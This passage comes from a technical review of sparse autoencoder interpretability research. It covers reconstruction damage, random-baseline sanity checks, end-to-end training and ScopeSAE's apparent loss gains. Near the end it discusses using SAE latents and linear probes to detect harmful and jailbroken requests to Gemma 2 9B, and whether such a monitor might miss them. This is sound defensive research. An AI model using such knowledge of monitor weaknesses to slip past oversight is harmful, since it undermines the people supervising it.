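One way to distinguish these cases is to let the later layers adapt to the reconstructions. Chen and colleagues did this with low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. In place of Wx, an adapted layer computes

Wx + PQx

where P and Q are two thin matrices whose product has the same shape as W. Training changes only P and Q, and leaves W and the SAE alone. It aims to make the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the degraded model's as small as possible. After 15 million tokens of training, the adapters had removed 30 to 55 per cent of the loss increase in the Gemma 2 models, depending on the SAE and the layer.

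These adapters were only in the layers after the SAE. Since the SAE was on the residual stream, those layers received only its reconstructions, so whatever the adapters recovered was either still in the reconstructions or possible to guess from them. Roughly a third to a half of the loss increase was therefore not due to the SAE destroying information the model needed. This estimate could be too high, because adapters may learn to guess better from poor information, or too low, because training had not fully converged.

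Adapting only the first layer after the SAE gave 88 per cent of the loss reduction from adapting all the later layers. Chen and colleagues suggest that the mechanism may be fairly simple. Perhaps the adapted layer mostly translates the reconstructions into a form that the rest of the model can use. It probably does more than restore their length, since Gurnee's length correction in GPT-2 small did not remove the excess damage. Although average loss fell, loss rose on 37 per cent of tokens.

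### Whether fine-tuning improves the explanation

When the adapters come after the SAE, the same text activates the same latents at the same strengths as before. The later layers have learned to make better use of the researcher's description of the activation, but the description itself has not improved.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues adapted every layer of Gemma-2-2B. Adapting the layers before the SAE also changes the activations that the SAE describes. The degraded model became more accurate, and the accuracy of a classifier that used a single latent rose from 73 to 76 per cent, but the score for how well a language model could explain the latents stayed at 0.83.

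Benchmark scores partly recovered, but the amount depends on which model is the baseline, because fine-tuning changes the model even when the SAE is removed. Without an SAE, the 9B model scored 70.0 per cent on MMLU before fine-tuning and 68.8 after, while the 2B model rose from 49.3 to 50.0. The table therefore compares the fine-tuned model with the SAE inserted against both the original model and the fine-tuned model without the SAE. All figures are in percentage points.

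| Benchmark and model | Drop before fine-tuning | Drop after, from the original | Drop after, from the fine-tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 2B | 5.1 | 3.5 | 4.2 |
| MMLU, 9B | 5.8 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
| MMLU, 27B | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| HellaSwag, 2B | 4.1 | 2.9 | 3.9 |
| HellaSwag, 9B | 2.9 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| HellaSwag, 27B | 4.3 | 2.6 | 2.8 |

The average drop shrank from 3.9 points to 2.6 in the first comparison and to about 3 in the second. Each drop has a standard error of 0.5 to 0.7 points if we treat the runs as independent, so the individual rows aren't worth interpreting.

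A more serious worry is that a model trained to reproduce the original's predictions may compute them differently. Chen and colleagues checked for this by comparing activations after the SAE with those of the original model on 500,000 tokens. Fine-tuning slightly reduced the average distance between them and slightly increased their cosine similarity. They conclude that, with the same SAE, the fine-tuned model follows the original computation more closely than the model without fine-tuning.

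This is mildly reassuring, but the changes were small, and a small average distance can hide a large change in a direction that matters. A more direct test would disable the same attention heads in both models and check whether the same answers change. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that changing the model may be unacceptable for some purposes, and that they have not shown it helps researchers find more faithful circuits. The adapters seem more useful for diagnosis than for repair. They can show that information survived the SAE, but someone who wants to explain a particular model still has to explain the unadapted version.

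### A preserved ability may not depend on the latents

A dictionary can preserve all of a model's behaviour without explaining any of it. Suppose a dictionary has two latents for each number in the activation, one for positive values and one for negative. For GPT-2 small, that makes 1,536 latents, of which 768 are active on a typical token. The reconstruction is perfect, so the degraded model is identical to the original, but the latents are just the original numbers split by sign. A limit on L0 rules out this dictionary, so a behavioural result means little without the L0. A low L0 is not enough either, because a dictionary with a separate latent for every activation in the test text would reconstruct those activations perfectly with one latent per token and still not explain them.

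An ability can also survive because the model has another way to do the same thing. If an SAE replaces the output of one attention layer, the rest of the residual stream bypasses the SAE and may carry the same information. Even with an SAE on the residual stream, later layers may be able to recompute an answer from what the reconstruction preserves about individual words.

For a single component, the obvious control is to replace its output with its average output. If the model still answers the chemistry questions with the average in place, then its answering them with the SAE inserted is no evidence that the SAE captures anything about chemistry. This control is less useful on the residual stream, where averaging leaves the model able to do almost nothing, so a better comparison there is an SAE that has learned as little as possible.

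*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) trained three such baselines. The first kept the latents' directions fixed at random values. The second kept the encoder weights fixed at random values, so chance largely determined which inputs activated each latent. The third let the directions change but kept their cosine similarity to their random starting points at 0.8 or above. The table shows results for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 latents and an L0 of 160.

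| SAE | Variance explained | Classification from one latent | Editing facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classification test measures how well a single latent identifies a property of a text, such as its sentiment or language, and guessing scores 0.5. In the editing test, the researchers swap latent strengths to change one fact without changing others. For example, they might try to make the model place Paris in Japan while still giving French as the language spoken there.

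The baselines also performed well when inserted into the model. The two with fixed random parts had somewhat higher loss and KL divergence than fully trained SAEs. The one with nearly random directions did about as well as a fully trained SAE of an older type, and sometimes better. A small loss increase is therefore weak evidence that training has found the directions the model uses.

Korznikov and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. Across their experiments, trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons, and did significantly better on classification in 21 and on editing in 20. No single baseline matches the trained SAE in every column of the table.

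The strongest baseline is also less random than it sounds. A direction that keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point can still reach 0.6 with a real feature at right angles to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a similarity of only about 0.02, so a direction can still learn a lot under this limit. A stricter limit of 0.95 lowers the maximum to about 0.3. Under that limit, variance explained fell to 0.69, but the editing score fell only to 0.68, so the objection weakens the result but does not refute it.

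A test with artificial data supports Korznikov and colleagues' main point. They built activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, with about 20 active at a time. All four types of SAE explained 71 per cent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features and the fourth recovered 43 per cent. The recovered features were mostly the most common ones. If real SAEs behave this way, a degraded model could seem fine in most tests while its dictionary lacks most of the rarer features. Korznikov and colleagues present these results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

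Nobody seems to have run such baselines on MMLU or talked to a model with one inserted. This would be worth doing, because if a nearly random dictionary preserves the model's knowledge of chemistry as well as a trained one does, that preserved knowledge isn't evidence that the trained dictionary is a good decomposition.

### Training an SAE to preserve behaviour

Good behaviour is also weaker evidence when it was the training objective. An end-to-end SAE is trained to minimise the KL divergence between the original and degraded models' predictions instead of the squared length of the error term. This lets the SAE avoid using latents on parts of the activation that never affect the output, but the reconstruction no longer has to resemble the activation.

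Suppose the later layers use only the sum of the first two numbers in the toy activation (2.0, 1.0, 0.3). An end-to-end SAE could then output (3.0, 0, 0.3) and get a perfect score, although its squared error is about 39 per cent of the activation's squared length. This output keeps the sum but loses the two quantities that the model added. A penalty on squared error, as in the short final training stage described earlier, discourages such outputs.

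End-to-end training is also slow, because every step has to run the rest of the language model. In Chen and colleagues' experiments on Gemma-2-2B, it took 243 hours to reach a loss of 2.57 nats, while fine-tuning the model around an ordinary SAE took about 12 hours to reach the same loss. On Llama-3.2-1B, however, end-to-end training eventually reached a lower loss than fine-tuning.

### An SAE that seems to improve the model

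Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *ScopeSAE* that inserting their SAE into Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct reduced the loss by 0.20 nats, while an ordinary SAE with the same number of active latents, 64, increased it by 0.10. The new SAE's loss recovered is 103 per cent, higher than the 100 per cent a perfect reconstruction would score, so preserved behaviour measured this way is not a reliable sign of a good decomposition.

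The SAE works at a different layer for each token. At each layer from 3 to 11, Zeng and colleagues calculate

s = g · h

where h is the activation and g is the gradient of the log-probability of the next token, the direction in which a small change to h would raise that probability fastest. They insert the reconstruction at the layer with the highest score and leave the token's activations at the other layers alone.

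The problem is that "the next token" here means the one that actually comes next in the text, which the model is supposed to predict. Suppose two words are equally likely to come next. Inserting the SAE at layer 4 gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and inserting it at layer 9 gives them 0.4 and 0.6. A rule that chooses layer 4 when the first word is correct and layer 9 when the second is correct will always give the correct word 0.6. The loss is then 0.51 nats, although no prediction made without knowing the correct word could average less than 0.69. The model has not become better at predicting, because the rule gives each word 0.6 when that word is correct, and these two probabilities add up to 1.2.

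Using the correct next token to choose the layer could leak the answer, so Zeng and colleagues repeated the test using the model's own most likely next token instead. The loss still fell by 0.206 nats, which means a leak can't explain the result for this model. They also applied their layer choice to ordinary SAEs trained separately at each layer. The loss then rose by 0.081 nats, so the choice of layer doesn't produce the improvement by itself.

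The remaining improvement looks a lot like extra confidence. When the model's own prediction determined the layer, the loss fell by 0.469 nats on tokens where that prediction was correct and rose by 0.167 where it was wrong. These figures imply that the prediction was correct about 59 per cent of the time, which is why the average loss fell. Zeng and colleagues describe this as sharpening predictions that the model already supports, by removing parts of the activation that don't contribute to them. A simple check would be to lower the original model's temperature, which also sharpens its predictions, and see whether the loss falls as much without any SAE.

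The results for other models call for more caution. In Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, the loss fell by 1.15 nats, so the typical probability of the correct token more than tripled. Zeng and colleagues suggest that smaller models have more room for improvement. It seems more likely that the intact model was doing unusually badly on this text, or that the choice of layer leaked information about the next token, a possibility they report checking with predicted tokens only for the Llama model.

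The SAE also makes the Llama model behave less like the original than an ordinary SAE does. The paper reports KL divergences of 495 for this SAE and 109 for the ordinary one. These are probably totals for passages of 512 tokens, or about 1.0 and 0.2 nats per token. When Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the decoder to bring the predictions closer to the original's, the divergence fell to 98 and the improvement in loss disappeared. They treat this as evidence for their explanation, but a model that closely reproduces the original's predictions could hardly have a much lower loss. An SAE that improves the model's predictions has still changed the model, which matters to a researcher who wants to explain the original.

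### Usefulness without fidelity

Some researchers think this concern with fidelity is misplaced. Sam Marks, who worked on sparse feature circuits, doubts that exhaustive and highly accurate interpretability is worth much more than a vague, approximate kind. He thinks that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, the vague kind should be useful already. He was responding in 2025 to a post by Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which also thought a decent approximation might be enough to debug a model or detect deception. The team had tested this on a practical task.

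The task was to detect harmful requests in chats with Gemma 2 9B, including requests disguised with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around a model's refusals. The team compared a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the full activation, with classifiers that used only one or a few SAE latents. They expected the latents to do better on unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier with only a few meaningful inputs should be less likely to pick up accidental patterns in its training data.

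Instead, the linear probe was almost perfect even on the unfamiliar prompts. Classifiers using five or more SAE latents came close to it on familiar prompts but did worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the SAEs further on chats narrowed the gap but did not close it.

Marks objected that even a perfect SAE might not beat a linear probe here, so the result is weak evidence about whether SAEs decompose activations well. The DeepMind team replied that a clear gap still suggests that the SAEs had not found the right concept. Their post leaves open whether the model represents harmful intent as a single concept. Training a linear probe on the reconstructions could help explain the gap. If it did as well as the probe on the original activations, the information would be in the SAE's output but spread over many latents. If it did badly, the information would be in the error term.

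The latents did help the team quickly find accidental differences in formatting between the harmful and harmless prompts, such as whether they ended in brackets. But the team noted that other researchers had found similar problems with simpler methods. It gave SAE research a lower priority because of this experiment and disappointing results elsewhere on probing, steering and removing knowledge, though it still expected SAEs to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour.

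Marks sees more promise in cases where a researcher can't collect labelled examples of the thing to be removed. In the work on sparse feature circuits, he and his colleagues had a classifier that guessed people's professions from short biographies and relied partly on gender. They removed the latents that a person judged to be about gender, without using examples labelled by gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well. This makes Marks less confident that the method will work on harder problems, but he doesn't think it refutes the idea.

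In these uses, the model runs on its original activations, and the researcher only reads the latents or trains a classifier on them. The damage caused by inserting the SAE then doesn't affect the model's behaviour, but it can still be a sign that the latents are missing information. If inserting the SAE makes the model stop recognising harmful requests, a monitor that reads only the latents may miss them too.

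Steering without the error term is different, because the damage directly affects the model's replies. Zeng and colleagues steered Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct this way and had GPT-4o compare each reply with the original model's. With an ordinary SAE, GPT-4o preferred the steered reply only 26 per cent of the time when they amplified latents associated with helpful replies, and 34 per cent when they suppressed those latents. If the latents had the intended effect, amplifying them should have improved the replies. Insertion damage could explain why both changes made the replies worse, but this comparison doesn't separate it from the effect of steering.

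With the ScopeSAE method, the figures were 62.5 and 35 per cent, so the SAE with the larger KL divergence from the original model was better for steering. This supports the view that the most faithful SAE need not be the most useful, but the evidence is only suggestive because there were about 50 prompts for each latent and direction.
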